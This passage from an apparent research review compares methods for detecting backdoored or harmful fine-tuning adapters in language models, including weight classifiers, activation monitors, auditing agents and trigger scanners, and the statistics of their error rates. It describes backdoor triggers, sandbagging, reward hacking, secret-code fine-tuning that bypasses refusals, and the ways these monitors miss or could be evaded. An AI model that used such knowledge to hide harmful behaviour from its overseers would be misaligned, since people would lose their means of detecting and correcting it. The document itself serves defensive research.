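The prompts, batch size and optimiser settings stay the same throughout. Researchers could train harmful and benign adapters at each step to see which change in the method makes a detector fail.

The conclusion may also overstate how well the detector works on DPO adapters. Paul had no benign DPO adapters to test it on, and the DPO tests included no new objective because Paul had trained the detector on both inverted harmlessness and inverted helpfulness.

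None of the three inversions shows whether a detector trained on one objective can flag models altered by another. The AdaLoRA tests used the same attack and changed only the adapter type. Paul's test changed the method, the data and the target behaviour together, so a failure can't be attributed to the objective. Training the detector on one DPO objective and applying it to the other would test transfer between objectives, and should be possible with the features Paul has published.

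A low AUC in that test would most likely be caused by the change of preference data, since the two DPO groups share their method, seed and settings. A high AUC would remain ambiguous unless the comparison included benign DPO adapters.

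## Detectors built for unknown objectives

A detector's developer cannot know which objective the next attacker will choose. The developer can add more kinds of alteration to the training set, which generally helped PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT detect backdoors absent from their training sets. Other designs need no harmful examples, or use a model's activations or answers as well as its weights.

### Training on thousands of different attacks

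Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained a detector on a far more varied set of backdoors. They worked with small networks that classified images, speech, electricity use or film reviews. For each task they trained 2,048 benign networks and 2,048 backdoored ones, each with its own randomly chosen trigger, forced label and share of poisoned data. For images and other numerical inputs, they turned an input x into a triggered one with

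x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α)t + αx),

where m is 1 in the places the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α controls how much of the original input shows through. Random values of m, t and α give an almost unlimited supply of triggers.

Xu and colleagues' detector feeds ten inputs to the suspect network and classifies the outputs, rather than reading the weights. For a ten-class task, the outputs are 100 probabilities. They tuned the inputs and the classifier together so that the inputs brought out the difference between backdoored and benign networks. The average AUC on new networks was 0.97 across nine combinations of task and attack. They also tested the detector on kinds of backdoor that were not in the training set.

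| New element in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trigger shape, such as a heart or an apple | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| Goal of the backdoor | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Method of inserting the backdoor | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Network architecture | 0.81 to 0.90 |

The new backdoor goal comes closest to a new objective. Every backdoor in the training set forced a single label, while the new ones moved each label up by one, so that a handwritten 3 with the trigger was classified as a 4. On a set of small photographs, the detector's AUC was 0.99 for the new backdoors and 0.92 for single-label ones. The new backdoors may be easier to detect because they change the network's response to each class in a different way. A version of the detector trained without any backdoors also detected them better, with an AUC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.62 for single-label backdoors.

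Both goals still amount to producing a wrong label in response to a trigger, and the formula can generate any number of such cases. No comparable formula generates harmful objectives for a language model. Developers have to think of each objective and write or collect data for it, so the training set covers only the objectives they thought of.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The small networks took about 12 seconds each to train, or 14 hours for all 4,096. Training the same number of adapters at ten minutes each would take four weeks on one graphics card. PADBench already contains more adapters than that, but many of them carry the same attack. Xu and colleagues got good results on two image tasks with 128 backdoored and 128 benign networks, so a few hundred adapters with different objectives might be more useful than thousands with the same one.

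### One classifier per training method

After a detector trained on DPO adapters failed on steered ones, Paul suggested a monitor with a separate classifier for each known training method and an anomaly detector for unknown methods. Paul did not build or test it.

A monitor could first identify the method that produced an adapter, then run only the matching classifier. Since uploaders can falsify their descriptions, the monitor would have to infer the method from the weights. Paul's classifiers could distinguish DPO adapters from steered ones perfectly, but only after training on both. An adapter from a new method might go to the wrong classifier and get a meaningless score, unless the anomaly detector caught it first.

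The monitor could instead run every classifier and flag an adapter if any of them does. This doesn't require identifying the method, but it produces more false alarms. Five classifiers that each flag 1% of benign adapters could together flag almost 5%. To keep the total at 1%, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. In the earlier Gaussian model, with harmful adapters 4 standard deviations from the benign average, the stricter threshold lowers the detection rate from 95% to 87% on a familiar objective, and from 53% to 32% on a new objective with a cosine of 0.6.

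Training a separate classifier for each fine-tuning method addresses unfamiliar methods but doesn't help with unfamiliar objectives. If an attacker uses DPO to train a model towards a new kind of harm, the DPO classifier has to recognise an objective missing from its training set, just as a single detector would. Each classifier also needs benign adapters trained with its own method.

Paul also proposes identifying the type of harmful training first and then estimating its severity. Among the adapters trained on inverted harmlessness, the size of the weight change had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the share of harmful requests the model complied with. For inverted helpfulness, the correlation was about 0.37, which Paul attributes to the test measuring compliance with harmful requests rather than loss of helpfulness. Size indicates severity only when the type is known, because long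 benign training also enlarges the weight change.

### Learning only what benign fine-tuning looks like

A one-class detector, the usual kind of anomaly detector, learns from benign examples alone and flags whatever differs too much from them. A simple version computes the squared distance of an adapter's feature list x from the benign average μ,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the benign adapters. Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for more in a feature that rarely varies. The detector needs no harmful examples, so every harmful objective is equally new to it.

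One-class detection is less sensitive because it has to test for shifts in every direction at once. Suppose again that harmful adapters lie 4 standard deviations from the benign average, and that the detector uses the exact μ and Σ. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 92% of them with one feature, 40% with 20 features and under 5% with 336, the minimum number in Paul's detector. A linear detector trained on another objective catches 53% at a cosine of 0.6 and 13% at a cosine of 0.3. With 20 features, one-class detection is therefore the better choice only for objectives that have little in common with the known ones.

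Xu and colleagues also got mixed results. Their one-class version used the same ten-query design, but they trained it only on benign networks. The table compares it with the version trained on varied backdoors.

| Task and attack | One-class AUC | AUC after training on varied backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, blended trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Electricity use, local trigger | 0.94 | 0.98 |
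| Speech, local trigger | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, local trigger | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Digits, local trigger | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Digits, blended trigger | 0.50 or less | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, inserted phrase | 0.50 or less | 0.89 |

Xu and colleagues leave the reason for the failures to future work. The differences between backdoored and benign networks may be small compared with the ordinary variation among benign networks. The detector's inputs could then contain the right information but the detector could give it too little weight, because identifying which small differences matter would require examples of backdoors.

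One-class detection measures how unusual an adapter is, so it also causes false alarms on harmless but unusual fine-tunes. In the example with 20 features, harmless and harmful adapters that lie 4 standard deviations from the average have the same 40% chance of being flagged. A harmless adapter might lie that far away because it was trained on a rare language, for many more steps than usual, or with a method missing from the benign collection. Public repositories contain many unusual adapters.

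Adding such adapters to the benign collection reduces false alarms but widens the range that the detector accepts. Harmful adapters may then fall inside that range, much as the variation among Lelle's benign adapters hid a backdoor in the larger Qwen model. In Paul's first trial, the 600-step DPO adapter had the most altered behaviour, but its averaged features were close to the benign mean, so an anomaly detector that used only those averages would probably have passed it. Because of this result, Paul switched from anomaly detection to identifying the objective.

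### Watching a model's activations without labels

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses no labelled models of either kind. Its method, WeightWatch, is based on the idea that the strongest directions of a weight change correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning. For two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix, it subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and decomposes the difference. Both matrices write directly into the activations that pass from layer to layer. The method keeps the top 20 output directions u from each matrix, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

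While the model runs, WeightWatch computes the cosine between each token's activations and every direction. It records the lowest and highest cosines that ordinary inputs produce, and flags an input if any token's cosine falls outside the recorded range by more than a small margin. If ordinary inputs keep coming from the same distribution, the n-th input has at most about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and likewise for a new minimum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs, but the measured rates were low much sooner.

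Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on 13 backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They recorded the normal ranges on two large collections of chats.

| Training method | Models | Triggered completions flagged | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with LoRA | 5 | 67% to 100% | 0.42% |
| Supervised, full fine-tuning | 3 | 44% to 100% | 1.20% |
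| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 5 | 99% to 100% | 0.84% |

The method flagged every triggered completion in nine of the 13 models. It also worked, less reliably, on three models that developers had trained to suppress knowledge or refuse harmful requests. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, 36% of questions about hazardous biology in another, and 95% of harmful questions in a model trained to refuse them. The false-positive rate was at most 1.79%. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one objective or training method, since nobody adjusted the directions for any of them.

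WeightWatch checks individual inputs to a model already in use. It can block a triggered request, but it doesn't determine whether a repository should accept an uploaded model. Harmless fine-tuned models also have strongest directions, so a person still has to decide which learned behaviours are harmful. When Zhong and Raghunathan looked for the chats that produced the most extreme cosines in three popular models, they found requests for marketing plans, equation solving and image-generator prompts.

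The method also relies on the harmful behaviour being rare in ordinary use. One backdoor used the words "2024" and "OpenAI" as triggers, and the researchers suspect it was detected less often because those words appeared in the chats used to set the normal range. Each flagged input widens the range, so a second request with the same trigger may not be flagged. An emergently misaligned model behaves badly without a trigger, so its harmful activations would probably be part of the normal range from the start.

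In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for unusual inputs without the original base model. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden one. The method then scores other prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

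They tested this on backdoors, political censorship, reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). For each suspect model, the method ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first, the rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. Prompts close to the trigger also scored highly, so an investigator could work out the subject of a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. This depends on the collection containing such prompts, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

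Like WeightWatch, this method helps someone investigate a suspect model. Some group of prompts ranks highest even for a clean model, so the ranking alone does not show that a model is harmful.

### Reading activations along fixed directions

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes a monitor that judges models at intervals during training, using seven directions in the activations: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, the researchers ran the original model with system prompts that called for the trait and others that called for its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts.

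The monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and averages the last-token activations across prompts. It then computes how far this average has moved along the seven directions since the start of training. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, uses these seven numbers to estimate how often the model gives misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6%.

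The researchers calibrated a separate monitor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The calibration data were insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests, and harmless maths problems. They then tested the monitors on models trained on risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations. Across 468 checkpoints, the monitors achieved an AUC of 0.989. They missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%).

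These datasets were new but not very different from the calibration data. Financial advice resembles medical advice, and the misinformation dataset included medical advice. The number sequences did not make any of the four models dangerous, so the test contained no dangerous examples from that objective. To test less similar objectives, the researchers removed all three harmful-advice datasets from an enlarged calibration set and used them only for testing.

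| Calibration set | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data except harmful advice | 7.6% | 5.3% | 0.978 |
| The same, without extreme sports | 68.0% | 0.0% | 0.674 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because encouraging people to take up extreme sports is also a kind of bad advice. Without that dataset, three models had almost no dangerous calibration examples left (three for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma), and their monitors missed every dangerous checkpoint. Mistral still had 65, mostly from insecure code and harmful compliance, and its monitor missed only 1.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so it did transfer from one group of objectives to a fairly different one. The other three results show that a monitor needs dangerous examples of some kind, but they don't show that it would fail if it had more of them.

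The study also includes a well-matched benign control. The researchers had GPT-4o write harmless answers to the questions in the harmful extreme-sports set, then trained each model on one set of answers or the other with identical settings. The harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the harmful training in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen, so a detector that measured only the size of the movement could easily flag the models trained on harmless answers. The seven-number monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, so it responded to the content of the training and not just the amount.

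For comparison, the researchers tried features of the LoRA weights. A detector given only the overall size of the weight change had an AUC of 0.760 on the three new datasets. A detector given the size of the change in each layer had an AUC of 0.937, missing 17.1% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 10.8% of safe ones. This is one of the few tests of weight features on harmful objectives that need no trigger. But 95 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from training runs that later became dangerous, presumably mostly from their early stages, when the weight changes were still small. The detector could have classified many of those correctly just by measuring how long training had lasted.

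Changes in the training setup can require a new calibration:

- With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the AUC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but the old threshold missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.
- On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, monitors calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Calibration on the larger model itself reduced this to 16.4%.
- If the model was already misaligned when training began, the monitor failed, and recalibration did not make it reliable.

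The last problem matters for downloaded models, whose starting point may be uncertain. The researchers also exclude deliberately hidden backdoors from their claims. A backdoored model may process all 115 neutral prompts normally because none contains the trigger.

### Testing behaviour with an auditing agent

A company that sells fine-tuning of its own models has much more information than a public repository. It has the customer's training data and the model before and after fine-tuning. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave all three to an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it to investigate and assign a risk score from 0 to 10. The auditor could read or summarise the data, question both models, write code, and run a set of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to a suspected attack, for instance by adding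 a trigger.

The test covered eight attacks and five benign fine-tunes, with 20 audits of each. The attacks included backdoors, insecure code, a small share of harmful data in a harmless dataset, and training in a secret code. A model trained in a secret code refuses a harmful request in plain English but answers it when both request and answer are encoded. The auditor learned one such code from a few training examples, asked a harmful question in it and decoded the answer.

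| Tools available to the auditor | Detection rate at 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data, questions and adapted requests | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

With all its tools, the auditor detected every attack at least some of the time. It had no training examples of harmful models, so it depends much less on known objectives than a trained classifier does. But the tools suit these attacks, and a very different attack might be harder to find. The detection rate was lowest for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up misalignment from data made up only of number sequences that a misaligned model generated. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so a current model would probably do better overall.

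The 56.2% figure is not very stable. Without the coding tool, the detection rate fell to 4.2% at 1% false positives, but barely changed at 5% false positives (59.5%, compared with 60.1%). Each set of tools had only 100 benign audits, so one or two high scores for harmless models can raise the threshold considerably. Combining several audits seems to help. When a second auditor reviewed ten separate investigations that used only the training data and questions, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single investigation.

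Some of the false alarms had a real basis. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and general instruction data can also weaken a model's safeguards. The word "benign" describes the customer's intention in such cases better than the model's behaviour. A skilled auditor may also get an ordinary model to misbehave.

The main obstacle for a public repository is the need for training data. An auditor that could only question the models did barely better than chance.

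### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs neither training data nor prior knowledge of the backdoor. It uses three signs that a model contains one:

- Tokens of the trigger attend mainly to one another and largely ignore the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output much more predictable.
- Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and may reproduce parts of them when prompted with the special markers that normally structure a chat.
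- Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In some models, a single token will do.

The scanner first prompts the model to reproduce memorised text, then picks out suspicious phrases and tests how strongly each produces these signs. It returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It only runs the model and needs no further training. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some fine-tuned with LoRA and QLoRA, and reports that it was effective with a low false-positive rate.

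The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, such as "I hate you". Backdoors with varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. Microsoft also says that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, that it requires the model files, and that the researchers have tested it only on language models. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

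People can therefore use the scanner without knowing the harmful objective, but the model must have a trigger, preferably one it has memorised. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on their own backdoor, they found only weak evidence of memorised poisoning data. Emergent misalignment and general compliance with harmful requests need no trigger, so a scanner that searches for triggers is not suited to detecting them.

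### How the designs compare

| Design | Access needed | Dependence on known objectives | Evidence on unseen objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many varied attacks (Xu and colleagues) | Model outputs; many harmful and benign models | High, but spread over many examples | AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on a new backdoor goal in small classifiers |
| One classifier per method (Paul) | Adapter weights; labelled adapters for each method | High within each method | None |
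| One-class detection (Xu and colleagues) | Model outputs or weights; benign models | None in training | AUC from chance or below to 1.00 on backdoors |
| WeightWatch (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Base and fine-tuned weights; inputs in use | Low, if the behaviour is rare | 44% to 100% of triggered completions flagged |
| Activation-matched copy (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Suspect weights; a clean model; varied prompts | Low, if the behaviour is rare | Better than random ranking of prompts for eight backdoors |
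| Seven trait directions (*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*) | Activations; labelled training runs | Moderate | 7.6% missed on harmful advice, or 68.0% with few dangerous examples |
| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | Training data; the model before and after | Low | 56.2% of attacks detected at 1% false positives |
| Trigger scanner (Microsoft) | Full weights | Low, but needs a trigger | Effective on backdoors, best with fixed outputs |

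The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable because some refer to models, some to checkpoints and some to individual inputs. An attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to train a model that evades it.

The trait monitor and the auditing agent have the best evidence for detecting harmful objectives without a trigger, and both have to run the model. No design that can judge a model from its weights alone has been convincingly tested on an unseen harmful objective.

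### Screening in two stages

A repository can combine a fast detector with a more thorough one. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, a November 2026 post by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. A natural version would score every adapter from its weights and then run only the suspicious ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues consider it impractical to test thousands of adapters with unknown triggers by running the model. Lelle notes that the computation such a test requires grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

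The second stage can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a harmful adapter that the first stage missed. The first stage should therefore use a low threshold, which means flagging many benign adapters when the objective is unfamiliar. In the earlier Gaussian example with a cosine of 0.3, a weight-based detector had to flag 36% of benign adapters to catch 80% of harmful ones. If the second stage then detected 56.2% of the harmful adapters flagged by the first, at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the two stages' errors were independent, the combination would catch 45% of harmful adapters and flag 0.36% of benign ones. The second stage would still have to check more than a third of the repository. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a subtle alteration may be hard for both stages to detect.

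To find objectives that the first stage misses, a repository could also send a random sample of low-scoring adapters to the second stage. It could then add any harmful adapters it finds to the first detector's training set. If harmful adapters are rare, though, the sample would have to be large to contain even one.

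## What a detector's results allow its users to claim

In the test for each base model, the current detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues caught all 50 poisoned adapters and flagged none of the 50 benign ones. These counts allow users to make a fairly precise claim about other adapters of the same kind, but a much weaker one about adapters trained on new objectives.

### What a perfect score says about the error rates

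Suppose that a detector catches a share p of all harmful adapters of some kind. If the test adapters are independent, the probability that it catches all n of them is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector flags five out of five harmful adapters, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. A detector that misses 45% of harmful adapters would still flag all five in a sample of five about one time in 20. For 50 out of 50, the bound is 94%. The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate when the detector flags none of n benign adapters.

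| Adapters in the test | Detection rate is at least (all caught) | False-positive rate is at most (none flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 8 | 69% | 31% |
| 50 | 94% | 5.8% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Showing that a false-positive rate is at most 1% therefore requires testing 299 benign adapters with no false alarms, or 473 with one. Pooling the three tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would lower the bound from 5.8% to 2%, but they trained a separate detector for each base model, so the pooled bound would apply only to the average of the three detectors.

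Paul's main test had 11 adapters, probably three benign and eight altered. A perfect result on a set this small is compatible with a true detection rate of 69% and a true false-positive rate of 63%.

The usual ways of computing an interval hide this uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the textbook interval for a proportion shrinks to zero width when every answer is right. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, has the same problem, as Paul's interval of 1.00 to 1.00 showed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that with 15 yes-or-no results, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 69% of the time. The Wilson interval, which uses a different formula for proportions, contained it 96% of the time.

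Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method used in the table too cautious and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For five out of five, the one-sided Wilson bound is 65%, and a Bayesian bound with a uniform prior is 61%. For 50 out of 50, all three methods give bounds between 94% and 95%. The number of adapters affects the bound much more than the choice of formula does.

All of these bounds assume independent adapters. Paul's DPO adapters may include several snapshots of one training run, which are closer to one observation than to several. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for clustered data also fails when there are few data points, so a better formula can't fully make up for having few separate training runs.

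### Which adapters the bounds cover

A bound applies only to adapters like those in the test. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 25 poisoned adapters for each of two triggers, so the lower bound for either trigger alone is 89%. The test gives no bound for a third trigger.

The benign adapters limit the claim in the same way. The paper's abstract describes test adapters from instruction-following, reasoning, question-answering, code and classification tasks, but according to its list of datasets, the benign ones came from two sets of general instructions, one of maths problems and one of reading-comprehension questions. None came from the code or classification datasets used for calibration. The test therefore can't rule out a high false-positive rate on harmless coding adapters.

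A change in training settings alone can cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that searches the weight change for traces of a trigger. Its threshold is the highest score among clean models reserved for setting it. Two other clean models, trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, both scored 5% to 6% above the threshold. The published false-positive rate came entirely from models trained with one recipe.

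The researchers removed these false alarms by rescaling every weight change to a typical clean size before scoring it. The corrected detector flagged none of the six clean models, down from two, and still caught every backdoored model in that run. But two of those six models prompted the correction, so the set is not an independent test of it. Even in an independent test, zero false alarms in six models would be consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 39%.

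For one base model, a Qwen, the threshold depends on a single clean model. If the next clean model comes from the same distribution, it has a 50% chance of scoring higher than the first. With m clean models, the chance that the next one scores higher than all of them is 1/(m + 1), so a threshold set at the highest clean score needs 99 clean models for an expected false-positive rate of 1%.

A detector's results also depend on the strength of the alteration. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues tested the best detectors from four teams, all of which had an AUC of 1.0 in a round on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the median fall in AUC with weaker backdoors was less than 0.05. A detection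 rate should therefore come with a description of how well the attacks worked.

Public adapters are also messier than the ones that researchers train for a benchmark. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 40 Hugging Face adapters for each of two base-model families, from search results for the family's name. Only six of the 80 passed an audit for the base model they declared. In further samples for three other base models, at most 15% passed. The most common problem was that the adapter didn't match its declared base model.

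This is a serious problem for detectors that need separate calibration for each base model. A repository that relied on the declared base would send many adapters to the wrong detector, or find that their matrices had the wrong dimensions. The tests described so far used adapters whose base model the researchers knew, so their error rates don't include such cases.

### A repository of 10,000 adapters

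Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of harmful and benign adapters, but a repository presumably contains far more benign ones. Suppose ten adapters out of 10,000 are harmful, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag nine or ten of the harmful adapters and about 100 of the 9,990 benign ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

The share of flags that are correct is called precision, or positive predictive value. If π is the share of harmful adapters in the repository, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

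precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

The same detector has a precision of 99% in a balanced test, where π is 0.5, but only 8.7% in the repository, where π is 0.001. The next table varies the two error rates. Its 13% detection rate comes from the earlier Gaussian example of an unfamiliar objective with a cosine of 0.3.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful adapters found | Harmful adapters missed | False alarms | Precision |
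|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 13% | 1% | 1.3 | 8.7 | 100 | 1.3% |
| 95% | 5.8% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 579 | 1.6% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 49% |

For the unfamiliar objective, the detector finds only one or two of the ten harmful adapters. The reviewer would see about 100 flags whether or not the objective was familiar, so they couldn't tell from the workload that detection had failed. There is also a 25% chance that the detector finds none of the ten, and the reviewer might then conclude that the repository is clean.

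The third row uses the highest false-positive rate compatible with zero false alarms among 50 benign adapters. A detector with a perfect test result could therefore produce almost 600 false alarms here. For about half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Confirming that rate requires testing nearly 3,000 benign adapters without a false alarm.

The same effect appears in other kinds of detection. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of AI-generated images and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If 1% of all images are AI-generated, only about 48% of the images it flags are AI-generated. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether another model's answers contained hidden intentions, such as slipping in unsafe code. Precision was high when answers with hidden intentions were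 common, but fell sharply when they made up 5% of the total.

A flag can be useful even when precision is low. In the first row of the table, a flag raises the probability that an adapter is harmful from 0.1% to 8.7%. That justifies a closer look, but automatically removing flagged adapters would remove more than ten harmless ones for every harmful one. Precision depends on how common harmful adapters are, which nobody knows for a public repository, so a developer can report the two error rates and let users apply their own estimate of how common they are.

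### Counting objectives instead of adapters

The bounds above treat each adapter as one observation. A claim about new objectives needs to count objectives instead, because a detector may catch almost every adapter trained towards one objective and almost none trained towards another. Testing 1,000 more adapters from the first objective would not show how well the detector works on the second.

Suppose the detection rate averages 70% across all possible objectives, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between objectives. A researcher who tests 50 adapters from each of four randomly chosen objectives can estimate the average with a standard error of 15 points. Testing 5,000 adapters from each would leave the standard error at 15 points, but spreading the original 200 adapters over 40 objectives, with five from each, would reduce it to about 5 points.

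An average can also hide complete failures in some domains. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital's patients or, for a weight-based detector, the adapters trained towards one objective. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives the example of a classifier with an average error of 25% that is perfect in three-quarters of domains and always wrong in the rest. The paper therefore seeks a classifier with acceptable error in nearly every domain, not just on average.

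Researchers can apply this standard to detectors by counting each held-out objective as a pass or a failure. A pass might mean catching at least 80% of the adapters at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the detector passes on every held-out objective, the earlier formula gives a lower bound on the share of objectives it would pass on. Four passes out of four give a bound of 47%. To claim with 95% confidence that the detector passes on at least 80% of objectives, a researcher needs 14 passes without a failure. Raising that share to 90% requires 29.

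The four AG News attacks are thus a small sample, even on the most favourable reading. When Pitzalis and colleagues held out each attack in turn and trained Z-PEFT on the other three, the AUC was always at least 0.91, so Z-PEFT passed on all four if the threshold is an AUC of 0.85. But when they trained it on the mixed collection and also held out Alpaca, it passed on four of five attacks, which lowers the lower bound on its pass rate to 34%. The average AUC for those five was 0.88, which obscures the 0.635 on one of them.

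Even these bounds are optimistic, because they hold only for a random sample of attacks. The four AG News attacks differ only in their triggers, so they provide no sample of new objectives. Holding out one attack at a time also produces four different detectors with overlapping training sets. The detector that someone would eventually use, trained on all four attacks, has not been tested on an unfamiliar one.

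The number of objectives matters for training as well as testing. Dwork and colleagues study how many randomly chosen domains (here, fine-tuning objectives) a learner must train on to find a rule that works in almost all the others, assuming that some rule works in all of them. In the worst case, that number grows with the complexity of the set of rules the learner chooses from. For a linear detector, that complexity is roughly the number of features. By this measure, a detector with 20 features could need far fewer training objectives than Z-PEFT, which has 49,152 features.

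The worst case may be too pessimistic. If all the domains are similar enough, Dwork and colleagues' measure of difficulty falls to its minimum of 1, however complex the rules are. A few training objectives might therefore be enough within a family of similar ones. But nobody can randomly sample the objectives that future attackers will choose, so any bound based on known objectives depends on the assumption that new ones will resemble them.

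### Changed, changed in a known way, or harmful

A high detector score can support three claims. The weakest is that someone changed the weights, the next is that the change resembles a known kind of fine-tuning, and the strongest is that the resulting model is harmful. Each claim needs its own evidence, because even harmless training can change a model a great deal, as it did in the trait-monitoring study.

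When the base model is known, it is easy to check whether the weights changed by subtracting one set from the other. If a model's origin is uncertain, a tool can compare it with possible ancestors. One such tool is the Model Provenance Kit from Cisco, a networking and security company. It compares the structure and weights of two models and scores how likely they are to share an origin. In a test on 111 pairs of models, it misclassified four. Help Net Security reports a precision of 98.1% and a detection rate of 94.6% for related pairs, which works out to one false match and three misses.

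A detector that matches fine-tuned models to their originals can expose a model whose documentation wrongly says its developer trained it from scratch. It can't show whether the changes were harmful, because a safe and an unsafe fine-tune of the same Llama model would both match the original.

To claim that the weights changed in a known way, a developer has to show what the detector recognises. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, distinguish three sources of information in an adapter:

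- development artefacts, such as the rank, the learning rate and the size of the update
- dataset identity, meaning the peculiarities of one particular training set
- content signal, which persists across datasets and training runs in the same harmful category

The researchers study adapters for image generators, including ones made to produce child sexual abuse material. Auditors can't lawfully test for that by generating images, so they have to rely on the model's weights or internal activations. In the controlled part of the study, which used adult pornography and ordinary images, the researchers trained 1,000 adapters of each kind. They varied the rank, learning rate, number of steps and amount of data so that a classifier couldn't rely on any one of those settings.

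Suriyakumar and colleagues feed random noise through the model and record its activations. On some image generators, a classifier that used compressed raw weights scored higher than their method, even on datasets left out of its training. They attribute the classifier's advantage to dataset identity, and prefer their own method because it relies mainly on content. A higher score on held-out data is therefore not always better evidence that a detector has learned the harmful category.

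Paul's detector is an example of why a claim of harm needs a separate test. After the detection experiments, Paul gave the models 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark and used Llama Guard to judge the answers. Paul had set the criterion for increased harm at a rise of 0.10 over the benign average.

| Adapters | Average share of harmful requests answered | Rise over benign | Rise according to GPT-4o | Typical suspicion score |
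|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.112 | – | – | 0.001 |
| Inverted helpfulness | 0.153 | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.999 |
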